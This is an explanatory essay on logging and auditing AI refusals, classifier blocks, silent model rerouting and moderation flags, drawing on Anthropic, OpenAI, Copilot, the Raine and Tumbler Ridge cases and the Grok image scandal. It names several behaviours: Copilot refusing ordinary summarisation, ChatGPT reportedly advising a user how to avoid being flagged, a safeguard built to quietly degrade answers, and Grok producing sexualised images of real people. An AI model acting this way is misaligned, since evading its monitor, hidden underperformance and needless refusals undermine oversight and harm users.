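Anthropic's prices roughly indicate how often the filters are wrong. If a classifier blocks a request before the model has written anything, Anthropic charges for it in three categories: biology, competing models and reasoning extraction. As of September 2026, it says these are the categories in which it measures low volumes of false positives. Blocks for cyber harm and general harms are free at that stage, which suggests that Anthropic is less sure of them. The documentation gives no error rates, and a biologist still pays when the filter blocks a legitimate request.

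A classifier can also intervene after the model has written part of an answer. Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text, which is sensible for a product because the fragment may be unsafe or misleading. But the fragment may be the only evidence an investigator has of what triggered the classifier. A developer who wants to review blocks later would need to store it where users cannot see it.

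Anthropic warns that monitoring built only on error rates will miss blocks, because a blocked request returns HTTP 200. If a company sends 10,000 requests in a batch and classifiers block 400, the batch report will list those 400 as "succeeded". Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, signals a block even less directly. A blocked turn can carry the stop reason "end_turn", which usually marks a finished answer, so developers have to check a second field as well.

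An empty answer is ambiguous too. Claude sometimes returns no content with the stop reason "end_turn", typically because it has treated its turn as complete after receiving a tool's result. Anthropic attributes this mainly to how developers arrange the messages. A user who sees a blank screen may wrongly suspect that a filter blocked the answer or a server failed.

OpenAI lets developers request moderation results with each answer, including a score for each category of harm, whether the text was flagged, and the name of the moderation model. If the moderation check itself breaks down, the developer receives an error in place of the scores. Without this error, a missing flag could mean either that the text passed or that no check took place.

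For cybersecurity, OpenAI sometimes restricts access instead of blocking a single answer. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily revoke a customer's access to certain models if suspicious activity passes set thresholds. Requests then return the "cyber_policy" error. If the customer has not given each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI may cut off the whole organisation. An employee could then receive the error for a harmless request because of a colleague's earlier requests. Her own log would show when the restriction took effect, but the evidence for whether it was justified would be in the colleague's conversation.

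### Refusals written as ordinary text

A refusal written as ordinary text is the hardest to find in a log. In August 2024, a developer posted an example on OpenAI's forum under the title *The refusal in the API is always null*. The developer had instructed GPT-4o mini to turn users' input into prompts for a video generator, then sent it "how to build a bomb?" The model answered, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that." The finish reason was "stop", the value for a normal ending, and the refusal field was empty.

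OpenAI introduced the refusal field with Structured Outputs, a feature that makes the model's answers follow a format the developer specifies. OpenAI said the field would let developers detect refusals in code. The request in the forum post did not use Structured Outputs, which probably explains why the model's apology appeared in the ordinary text. An empty refusal field is therefore weak evidence that the model complied.

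Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about how a model's own refusals are signalled. *Handle streaming refusals* describes them as standard text, whereas a billing guide for the model Claude Fable 5 describes both classifier blocks and model refusals as having the stop reason "refusal" (Anthropic). A developer who wants to count every refusal has to check both the stop-reason field and the response text.

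Even the provider's support staff may have to guess which mechanism acted. In August 2025, a customer of Microsoft's Azure cloud, which also offers OpenAI's models, received "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request" with the status "incomplete", despite having switched off the content filters. Jha (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, replied that the model itself had "likely" refused. The status alone was not enough to identify the mechanism, since answers can be incomplete for several reasons.

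To count such refusals, someone has to classify the answers afterwards. The simplest method is to search for stock phrases such as "I can't assist". This takes little computation, but it misses a polite change of subject, and a search for just "I can't" wrongly catches "I can't recommend this book enough". A more flexible method is to give the request and answer to a trained classifier or a second language model, along with a written definition of refusal. People then label a sample by hand, and the developer compares their labels with the program's to measure how often the program is wrong.

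The definition of a refusal has to settle several awkward cases. Von Recum and colleagues (2024) sorted refusals into sixteen categories, which *Silenced by Design* (El Touny, 2026) condenses into two groups. In the first, the model should not answer, for example because the request would break the law or expose private information. In the second, it cannot answer because it lacks a skill, a tool or the necessary facts. Both can begin with "I can't help with that", but only the first involves a safeguard. Training methods have also blurred the line between refusing and complying. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give the most useful answer that is still safe, instead of choosing between the two, a method it calls safe completion. Without a third label, people will disagree about how to count an answer that explains how a class of explosives works but leaves out the quantities.

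Small error rates matter a great deal when refusals are rare. Suppose a company has 100,000 answers, of which 1,000 are refusals. Its classifier finds 95 percent of the refusals and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other answers. It will flag 950 real refusals and 990 normal answers, so more than half of the flagged answers are not refusals at all. The company can correct the total if it knows these error rates. With q for the share of answers flagged, s for the share of real refusals found and f for the share of normal answers wrongly flagged, the estimated refusal rate is

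(q − f) / (s − f)

Here that gives (0.0194 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01), or 1 percent, which is the true rate. But if the company had used its hand-labelled sample to estimate f at 0.5 percent, the result would have been about 1.5 percent, which is about 50 percent too high. A company could therefore report a rise or fall in refusals that came entirely from an error in measuring its classifier.

The correction also fixes only the total, not the labels on individual answers. Anyone investigating one person's complaint still needs the transcript to tell whether that answer was among the real refusals in the 1,940 flagged. Even a correct label describes only what the model wrote, and an agent can decline in words but still carry out the action.

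### Fallback: when another model answers

A blocked request can still get an answer if the provider passes it to a different model, usually a less capable one. Anthropic calls this fallback. Developers who use the API have to switch it on, and they can let Anthropic choose the fallback model or name up to three themselves.

Suppose a developer asks Claude Fable 5 to analyse a suspicious program, and a classifier blocks the request as a cyber risk. The API then sends the same request to Claude Opus 4.8, which answers. The response names Opus 4.8 as the model and gives the stop reason "end_turn", and the field for details of a block is empty. A marker in the content records the switch, the names of both models and the category of the block. A separate list records which model made each attempt and how much text it processed, but not the text itself. A dashboard that counts only the stop reason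 "refusal" will therefore miss this block, even though the response records it.

Later responses in the conversation contain less information about the refusal. For about an hour after a switch, the API may send further requests in that conversation straight to the second model, to avoid paying for attempts that would probably fail again. Anthropic adds no marker to these answers because no model has declined that turn. The list of attempts still shows that a fallback model ran, but the reason is in an earlier response. If the developer has deleted that response, the log no longer shows why the switch happened.

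With fallback, a refusal can also be partly the result of limited capacity. The API switches to the second model only after a classifier block, and if the first model is overloaded, it returns an ordinary error. But if the second model is overloaded when the API would switch to it, the API skips the attempt and returns the original refusal. The developer then sees a refusal for a request that the second model would have answered if it had capacity. The developer can recognize this case by the `recommended_model` field, which names a model to retry directly. Some proposed formats for refusal records keep separate DENY and ERROR entries, and this event would need both.

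In Anthropic's consumer apps, fallback to a second model is on by default. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, users see a notice of the switch and a label on the answer that names the model. The conversation then stays with the second model until the user switches back. If the user has turned fallback off, the conversation pauses instead, and the user can edit the message or send it to another model.

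The same page acknowledges false positives and says users should expect high fallback rates for cybersecurity work, even though Fable 5 can help with routine tasks in the field. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. If the log held only the user's messages, such a block would look inexplicable. To decide whether it was justified, a reviewer would also need the file or web page that the model read.

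### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing notices

OpenAI used a similar method in early 2026, but for a time did not notify many users. GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, was the first that OpenAI treated as having high cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated monitors looked for signs of suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber skills. Users could regain access by verifying their identity through a programme that OpenAI announced on 5 February in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026).

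OpenAI acknowledged that the monitors might flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, and asked users to report mistakes. It expected the measures to affect a very small portion of traffic. At first, only the latest alpha version of Codex's command-line program told users when OpenAI had rerouted a request. The company promised to add these notices to its other products within days. In the meantime, API request logs showed which model had answered, but few people would look there without a reason.

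According to the Hacker News post *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a user noticed on 12 February that Codex had become slower and felt different, switched on detailed logging, and found an entry that named GPT-5.2 as the model. The status was "completed", and the fields for errors and for incomplete answers were both empty.

If the Codex entry is genuine, it shows which model answered, but no field gives the reason. The user suspected the cyber checks, which fits OpenAI's description. Under UN Regulation 157, a car's log would have included a reason code for a comparable handover. A reason would have been especially useful here because OpenAI was mostly applying its checks to whole accounts at the time and planned to move to checks on individual requests. Under an account-level check, the request that raised suspicion may be different from the one that another model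 answers, so even a full transcript of the rerouted session might not contain the request that triggered the switch.

### Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard

The Codex log at least showed which model answered. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard it had designed to be invisible. In the system card, which describes the model's tests and risks, Anthropic said it would limit Claude's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) drew attention to the passage, quoting Anthropic's statements that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 "will not fall back to a different model".

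Under this design, the requested model would have returned a deliberately worse answer that ended normally. None of the usual signs in the developer's log (a stop reason, an error or a different model's name) would have distinguished it from an ordinary weak answer. If the classifier had misjudged a harmless request, the researcher who sent it might have spent days looking for a fault in her own code. Anthropic disclosed the policy in the system card, but developers couldn't tell when the safeguard had acted on their requests.

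Anthropic defended the restriction by saying that it "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate" its terms, which already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. After widespread criticism, it decided to make the safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), while warning that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, according to the announcement reproduced in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

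The change also lets outsiders find errors. Competing-model development is now one of the five categories in the API, so a developer can collect the blocked requests and show Anthropic which ones were harmless. By September, Anthropic counted this category among those with the fewest false positives. Nobody outside the company can check that ranking without its data, but developers can now collect counterexamples, which the original design did not allow.

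### Faults that users mistake for policy

Once users know that a provider may change how it answers them without saying so, they have reason to suspect a hidden policy whenever quality drops, but sometimes the cause is a fault. In September 2025, Anthropic traced a period of poor answers from Claude to three infrastructure bugs. Some users had thought the degradation was deliberate. One bug was a routing error that sent some requests to servers configured for a different purpose. The model's name in the response would not have revealed this error, because the requested model did answer.

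Users' complaints prompted the investigation, and Anthropic's routine tests had not caught the problem. The bugs overlapped and caused different symptoms on different hardware. The company's privacy controls also slowed the search by limiting engineers' access to the conversations in which the faults had appeared. Those controls protect users' privacy, so a provider can't simply remove them to make debugging easier. When users submit a bad answer as feedback, engineers can examine it without opening everyone else's conversations.

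OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* describes a similar search for technical causes after Codex's results seemed to get worse. One possible cause was compaction, in which the software summarises a long conversation so that the model can continue it. OpenAI found that a growing share of sessions used compaction, and its tests confirmed that performance fell with each compaction in a session. It changed the software to avoid summarising summaries and added a warning that long conversations can make the model less accurate.

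Usage records in that search showed that compaction had become more common, which could have been a coincidence. Controlled tests then showed that compaction could cause the decline. Neither could rule out that a hidden policy also contributed. To do that, an outsider would need a record of every change to the system during the period, including changes to its safeguards.

### Copilot's "blocked content"

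Most chatbot users see only the message on the screen, not the API response. El Touny asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise a magazine article and a think-tank report about the use of AI in the war in Gaza, including an Israeli system called Lavender. Copilot declined, citing "blocked content". ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok summarised the material without warnings. Before submitting her paper, she tried Copilot again. It refused again and gave a fuller explanation only after further prompting.

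El Touny argues that the refusal felt more like censorship than protection. Her comparison with the other chatbots is good evidence that the topic did not make refusal unavoidable, but weaker evidence about Microsoft's motives, since it concerns one user and two documents. Users cannot tell from the message whether the model declined, a filter matched violent words or images, or Microsoft had blocked the subject. El Touny assigns the refusal to three categories at once: a developer's instruction, hazardous information and graphic content. The phrase "blocked content" fits all three, though each would need a different remedy.

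Copilot's later explanation does not settle the matter either. A chatbot that explains its own refusal is generating more text, and it may have no access to the filter's record. Someone would have to compare the explanation with Microsoft's log to know whether it is correct. El Touny collected other cases through a short online survey. In one, ChatGPT refused a question about a technical control in the US government's AI Action Plan, citing safety, and then answered once the user had rephrased it. This could have been a spurious stop, or the first wording could have resembled something dangerous, and the user had no way to find out which.

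El Touny suggests content warnings, age checks or a sentence that names the sensitive subject. These would tell users more than "blocked content", but would not identify the mechanism that acted. OpenAI's messages have a similar limit. OpenAI says users may see "This content can't be shown", while older wording, still used in some versions, names the suspected risk, such as cybersecurity or biological safety.

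Providers have some reason to withhold detail. Anthropic charges for certain blocked requests to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and a precise explanation would help the same attackers. If each response included a score, someone could change a few words, see the score fall from 0.91 to 0.84, and continue until the request passed. Without the score, the attacker learns only whether each attempt succeeded. El Touny proposes, less flatteringly, that companies may find it easier to block a controversial subject than to risk a lawsuit or bad publicity. Vague messages serve both purposes, so they are not evidence for either motive.

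The argument about attackers applies to what a provider shows everyone immediately. It does not justify failing to record the score, the threshold and the classifier's version, or withholding them from an auditor investigating a complaint months later. Anthropic already attaches an identifier to each API request and asks developers to quote it when they contact support about certain blocks. A reviewer could use that identifier to match a developer's sparse record to a fuller one on the provider's servers, if the provider had made one and not yet deleted it.

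## Flagged conversations as evidence: Raine v. OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

The fuller record on a provider's servers can help a customer who complains, but it can also become evidence against the provider. OpenAI scores ChatGPT conversations for signs of danger and flags those that score too high. Such flags are central to two cases. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, allege that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of messages in his chats but never ended a conversation. In the other case, OpenAI closed the account of a user who wrote about gun violence but did not tell the police. About eight months later, she carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

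### What the Raine family alleges

Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork, and died on 11 April 2025. On 26 August, his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. Their original *Complaint* (2025) includes claims for product liability, negligence and wrongful death. In a later version, they accuse OpenAI of "intentional misconduct" instead of "reckless indifference", according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen's Death*.

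The later version, Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, alleges that OpenAI's moderation system gave every message and image a probability score in categories such as self-harm and violence. The family's lawyers count 377 messages that the system flagged for self-harm, of which 181 scored above 50 percent and 23 above 90 percent. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. According to the lawyers, OpenAI's systems never stopped any of Adam's conversations.

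Of the 377 flagged messages, 196 scored 50 percent or less, so the number of serious warnings could be 377, 181 or 23, depending on the threshold. A score of 90 percent doesn't mean the danger was real nine times out of ten unless someone has checked the scores against actual cases.

It is also unclear when the system produced these scores. The lawyers present them as a record that OpenAI's systems made in real time. But the first complaint already contained the same counts, as Tech Policy Press reported, and plaintiffs rarely have a defendant's internal logs before they sue. OpenAI offers a moderation tool to outside developers, and the lawyers attribute one of the scores to it. The lawyers may have run Adam's saved chats through that tool after his death. If so, the figures show what OpenAI's technology could detect, which is weaker evidence than a log of what it did detect at the time.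 A stored entry with a timestamp and the version of the moderation model would show when each score was produced.

The lawyers say the tool scored the last image Adam uploaded, on the day he died, at 0 percent for self-harm. The image followed months of flagged messages, but a lower threshold would not have caught it. The lawyers argue that OpenAI could have analysed whole conversations and would then have seen the danger growing.

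The family argues that OpenAI chose to design ChatGPT without a way to stop these conversations. Their lawyers allege that in May 2024 OpenAI stopped having ChatGPT refuse to discuss self-harm and instructed it to stay in the conversation instead, and that in February 2025 it removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content. They point out that ChatGPT refused Adam's request for a picture of a public figure, and argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build a refusal.

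If these allegations are true, the log contains no stop because OpenAI had not designed one for this situation. Otherwise, a safeguard existed and failed. On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, which gives some support to the second explanation. Both explanations could be true, since a company can weaken a rule and also apply the remaining rule unreliably.

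### OpenAI's answer and the state of the case

OpenAI answered the lawsuit in November 2025, arguing that a full reading of Adam's chats shows ChatGPT did not cause his death, according to Insurance Journal. The company said the chatbot had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it. Euronews (2025) reported that OpenAI also attributed the death to his "misuse" of the product and argued that he should not have used ChatGPT without parental consent. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing" and said Adam had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

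The two sides' counts are compatible. ChatGPT can refer a user to a helpline and then continue the conversation, so there could have been 100 referrals, 377 flags and no ended conversation. Neither count shows whether the referrals came at the most dangerous moments or what ChatGPT wrote afterwards.

That can only be checked against the transcripts, and the parties have disagreed about who should see them. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the chats in the original complaint are selective and need context. The company gave the transcripts to the court under seal. By 17 December the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed, and OpenAI said it would follow the court's decision.

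The case has not gone to trial, so neither the family's figures nor OpenAI's reply has been proven. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against the company, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Raine is among the cases listed in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). The lawsuits were still at an early stage in August, when Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership structure for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

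New cases were still joining the proceeding that autumn, including one over the death of a woman with epilepsy who had stopped her medication, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general also brought separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October.

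### Tumbler Ridge: the account that OpenAI closed

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. Another 27 people were injured, according to The Standard. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy described the account's closure in a letter to Canada's minister for AI (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. They found a violation and banned the account, but did not refer her. The violation fell under "furtherance of violent activities", according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*.

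Van Rootselaar had described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, and about a dozen OpenAI employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police. Some saw a sign of real danger, but management decided not to alert them. This account comes from the Wall Street Journal, as retold in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*.

OpenAI has worded its threshold for a referral in two ways. A statement quoted in The Standard refers to a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others", while O'Leary wrote that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning". A believable plan for an attack eight months away would meet the first test but fail the second. To judge the decision, an investigator would need the exact rule that the reviewers applied in June 2025, for the same reason that a filter's log needs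 to include the filter's version number.

The shutdown worked as designed. The system detected a violation, people reviewed it, and OpenAI closed the account. But the record also showed that OpenAI's staff had considered whether this user might hurt someone. After the attack, people asked what duty the company had had to those outside the conversation.

After a ban, a company also can't see what a user does unless it recognises her when she returns. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, and although OpenAI had a system for finding banned users who return, O'Leary acknowledged that the company discovered the account only after police had publicly named the attacker. The June closure was justified, but OpenAI missed a chance to stop her when it failed to catch the second account.

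Canadian officials learned of the earlier ban late. The police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*. British Columbia's government says that OpenAI representatives met its officials on 11 February, the day after the attack, without mentioning the flag, and that the company asked for a police contact the next day, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Flagged Tumbler Ridge Suspect in 2025*.

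### What changed after the government intervened

Federal ministers met OpenAI on 24 February, and O'Leary sent her letter two days later. She promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds OpenAI's automated systems use to detect violence. She also said the company would work with the government on its criteria for referrals.

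O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had already revised its criteria "several months ago" with help from experts in mental health and policing. The new criteria allow for a user who poses an imminent risk without ever discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. OpenAI had decided against referral under the old criteria, but she wrote that it would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today.

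When OpenAI loosened its criteria, it could have used its enforcement records to apply the new criteria to accounts it had already closed for violence. If it had done so before February, it might have referred Van Rootselaar to the police in time. O'Leary's letter does not mention any such review, and her promises concern future detections.

In April Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier at the time, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to Fortune (2026). He had already called for a national threshold for when AI companies must report a user. Under such a threshold, the company would no longer decide whether a case must meet all the criteria for reporting or just one.

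Witnesses to the shooting announced 30 new lawsuits around the start of September, and Eby blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province filed its own suit. Eby's party has since lost power, and in November the departing attorney general asked the incoming premier to confirm he would continue the case, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026).

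The same article describes chats that the magazine Mother Jones published in September and November. According to the magazine, ChatGPT had praised a gun accessory that Van Rootselaar made and had advised her on how to avoid being flagged. If the chats are authentic, the model was undermining the system that monitored it. Their dates matter for the lawsuits because chats from before the ban could show what the reviewers knew when they decided against a referral, while chats from the second account would show only what OpenAI's systems failed to catch afterwards.

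### Whether a flag proves knowledge

Lawyers who rely on these records argue that the company's own system identified a danger, and that this counts as the company knowing about it because the company built the system to learn about dangers. They say the company could have ended the conversation or alerted someone, but it did not act, and a person died. The argument is attractive to plaintiffs because the defendant's own files contain the evidence that the system identified the danger.

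The second step is the most disputed. Lawyers distinguish actual knowledge from constructive knowledge, meaning that someone should have known. In the Tumbler Ridge case, a dozen OpenAI employees discussed the messages, so the company can't plausibly claim that it was unaware of them. In Raine, the figures describe automated scores. Without evidence that an employee saw those scores, they fit better with the claim that OpenAI should have known.

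Even a message that someone has read proves only limited knowledge. The reviewers knew that a user had written about gun violence but not that she would attack a school in February, and staff who read the same text disagreed about what it meant. OpenAI relies on this limit in another case, over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* (Curley, 2026) reports its argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that in October the company asked the court to dismiss three more suits over the same shooting, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product.

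Knowing about a danger does not necessarily create a legal duty to act on it. A passer-by who overhears a threat may have no legal duty to report it, but California courts have held since the 1970s that a psychotherapist may have to protect a patient's intended victim. Plaintiffs want courts to treat a chatbot company more like the therapist, on the grounds that it invites people to confide in its product and monitors what they write. OpenAI can reply that it has no clinical relationship with its users and has never met them.

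### Why most flags can be wrong

False positives slightly outnumbered real refusals in the earlier example, and the imbalance can be far greater here because dangerous users are rare. The following invented numbers show the effect.

| Invented figure | Number of users |
|---|---|
| Users in one week | 100,000,000 |
| Users planning serious violence (1 in 100,000) | 1,000 |
| Dangerous users the classifier flags (90 percent of them) | 900 |
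| Harmless users it flags by mistake (0.1 percent of them) | about 100,000 |
| All flagged users | about 100,900 |

Fewer than 1 percent of the flagged users are dangerous. With p for the share of users who are dangerous, s for the share of them that the classifier finds and f for the share of harmless users it flags, the chance that a flagged user is dangerous is

p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here that gives 0.000009 / (0.000009 + 0.00099999), or about 0.9 percent. Accuracy figures can hide this. The Raine complaint cites OpenAI's claim that its moderation tool detects self-harm content with up to 99.8 percent accuracy. In the invented example, a classifier that never flagged anyone would classify 99.999 percent of users correctly.

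Suppose human reviewers refer 80 percent of the dangerous users flagged to them and 2 percent of the harmless ones. They would report 720 dangerous users and about 2,000 harmless ones to the police. Roughly one referral in four would be correct, which makes a reviewed flag much stronger evidence than an automatic one. But the police would receive some 2,700 reports a week, and the company would still have missed 280 of the 1,000 dangerous users. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), so its real totals could be several times larger if the invented rates were close to right.

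This is a good reply to a claim that rests on one flag, but it is weaker against a long series of flags on one account, as alleged in Raine. Even a series is less conclusive than it looks, because the same error can repeat. A novelist writing a thriller might trigger a violence filter every day. But a reviewer who opened the account could probably tell a novelist from a teenager in distress within minutes, and the rising number of flags would have been a reason to look.

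How strong the reply is also depends on what the company would do with the flag. Showing a helpline number in 100,000 conversations by mistake does little harm, but if police officers go to 2,000 homes by mistake, some of those visits will end badly. A company could therefore be right not to call the police on weak evidence and still be wrong to let a conversation continue unchanged.

### Surveillance and the incentive to log less

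Review requires people to read private conversations. In the invented example, reviewers would open the chats of about 100,000 harmless people every week to find 900 dangerous ones. Some users who knew this would stop telling a chatbot about their worst thoughts, and the chatbot could not then direct them to help.

In 2025, OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy, according to *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*. Its policy on police referrals distinguished users who might hurt themselves from those who might hurt others. The Raine case suggests that a company has other options, such as contacting a parent. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and parents can now receive safety notifications about a teenager's use of ChatGPT.

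Treating flags as evidence of what a company knew could also discourage monitoring, because a company that looked for danger and recorded what it found would be in a worse legal position than one that had never looked. A company's lawyers may advise it to raise the threshold for flagging, delete scores quickly or keep employees from reading flagged messages.

The courts can reduce this incentive by holding companies responsible for what they should have known. A suit filed in October 2026 relies on that approach. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide, accuse OpenAI of failing to intervene although it could flag dangerous conversations and restrict users, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). Deleting the flags would be a poor defence because the claim rests on what OpenAI was able to do. Laws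 that set how long a company must keep its logs, discussed later, also limit the incentive.

### The order to keep deleted chats

Adam's parents learned about his conversations by searching his devices after he died. If he had deleted the chats, they might have found nothing, because OpenAI normally erases a deleted chat from its servers within 30 days. OpenAI suspended that practice for several months in 2025 because of a copyright case.

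The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar claims. The publishers wanted to use ChatGPT's logs to show how often it reproduced their articles, and they feared that people who used it to get around paywalls would delete the evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even when a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. The order exempted ChatGPT Enterprise customers and developers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their data. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

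OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to millions of people who had nothing to do with the case. One user asked to intervene and called the order a "nationwide mass surveillance program". Wang rejected this description because the order only required a private company to keep certain data for a lawsuit. She was right that preserving a chat does not show it to anyone, but preservation creates an archive that hackers can steal and other courts can demand. A user who deleted a conversation about an illness or a divorce also had reason to think it was gone.

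The order was in force when OpenAI closed Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025. It probably prevented the deletion of her chats, although OpenAI may have kept them anyway as part of its enforcement records. An order made because of a dispute over newspaper articles could therefore preserve evidence about a later shooting. Nobody knows in advance which conversations will matter, which is the best practical argument for broad retention. The main objection is that the same reasoning would justify keeping every conversation forever.

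OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved in October. The company still had to keep most of what it had already saved.

The dispute then shifted from keeping chats to handing them over. In November Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. OpenAI had wanted to search the sample and produce only the relevant conversations. It argued that 99.99 percent of the sample had nothing to do with the case, which would leave about 2,000 relevant conversations. Stein upheld Wang's order in January 2026. The judges reasoned that chats without any news articles could still be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence, and that removing identities and restricting who could read the sample protected users enough.

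Removing names protects some users better than others. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe is anonymous once the account details are gone, but a user who mentions being the only vet in a small town and then asks about leaving a marriage may still be identifiable to anyone who knows the town. A program can search for names, addresses and telephone numbers, but finding every combination of ordinary facts that points to one person is much harder. The court's limits on access therefore matter at least as much as the editing, and the users had no part in negotiating either protection.

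A company could protect more of its users' privacy by keeping flagged conversations for years and deleting the rest after 30 days. That would preserve the evidence for most disputes about whether a stop was justified. Some designers propose going further and storing hashes instead of prompts. But selective retention works badly when the system should have stopped and didn't. The image that scored 0 percent in Adam's case would be kept only because messages around it had scored higher. If a classifier missed every message in a dangerous conversation, the company would delete the whole transcript after 30 days, leaving only the user's copy.

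## The Grok image scandal and the proposal for verifiable refusal records

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, flooded his social network X with sexualised images, many of them of real people and some of children. Unlike failures to refuse in private chats, these were public, so researchers could count the images. But nobody outside xAI could count the requests Grok had refused, so outsiders had no independent record for checking the company's claims about its safeguards. A proposed log format that cites the scandal as its motivation is meant to provide such a record.

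### How the images spread

According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), people could use Grok through a chatbot inside X, a separate app and website, or an X account called @Grok, which replied to posts in public threads. Images that @Grok made in those threads were public by default. Other people could see images from the chatbot or the app and website only if the user shared a link.

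@Grok had been able to edit images since about April 2025. In July, xAI introduced Grok Imagine, a new image model that was better at preserving a real person's face. On 23 and 24 December it added a button for editing any image on X, including other users' photos. The companies say that within days "adversarial users" were getting around the safeguards with innocent-sounding words. xAI says it began investigating on 28 December. That day, the @Grok account apologised for sharing a sexualised image of two girls, whose ages it estimated at 12 to 16.

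In early January, X's Safety account warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). X restricted the image feature to paying users on 8 and 9 January and added technical blocks a few days later. After the 14 January restriction, the standalone Grok app reportedly still undressed real people in images, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

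### What the samples could show

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok made over 11 days from 29 December. It classed 12,995 of them, or 65 percent, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. With x such images in a sample of n, and N images in total, the estimate is

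N × x / n

Here that gives 4,600,000 × 12,995 / 20,000, or about 3 million. With a random sample of this size, chance would normally move the estimate by only about 30,000 either way.

The figure for children is based on far fewer images. The CCDH estimated 23,338, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, which implies about 101 images in the sample. Because of chance alone, the true number could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Sorting errors could affect the estimate as much, since the CCDH used AI to help analyse the sample, according to heise's *Analyses*. If the software had wrongly marked one image in 1,000 as a sexualised image of a child, and nobody had corrected it, about 20 of the 101 would be mistakes.

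The CCDH cautioned that it had not examined the original photos or the prompts, or determined whether anyone had consented. Some of the 3 million images may therefore show people who had agreed, so the total is not a count of images Grok should have refused to make. The New York Times published a lower estimate of at least 1.8 million, but it covered nine days and counted only images of women.

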